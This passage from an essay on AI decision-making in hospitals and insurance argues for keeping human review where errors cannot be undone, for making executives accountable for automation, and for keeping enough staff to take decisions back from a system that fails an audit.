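Human review is most worth keeping when an error can't be undone or the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. A few hundred clean audits are reassuring for 430-dollar claims, but they would probably miss a fatal mistake that happens once in 10,000 prescriptions. A person may also be there to listen to a defendant or explain a refusal, which matters even if the AI rarely makes mistakes. But these reasons justify a review only if the reviewer has time to do it. If a hospital can't give doctors enough time to review prescriptions, it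 should let the AI handle fewer of them.

### Who answers when nobody checks

A company that removes the check should also remove the reviewer's signature and tell customers that no person reviewed the decision. The executive who allowed the automation should answer for its errors, because that executive accepted the limit and the evidence. In Deng's framework, the people who own the risk set the limits and the allowance before they see the audit results. The system then records which groups it automated and how old the evidence was. After a serious error, an investigator could see whether someone ignored the audits, set a reckless limit or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

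The company also has to keep enough people to hear appeals and take decisions back from the system. If the system fails an audit, the 700 simple claims return to the reviewers that day, adding 17.5 hours of work. An insurer that had dismissed everyone it no longer needed would have to delay the claims or leave the faulty system running.
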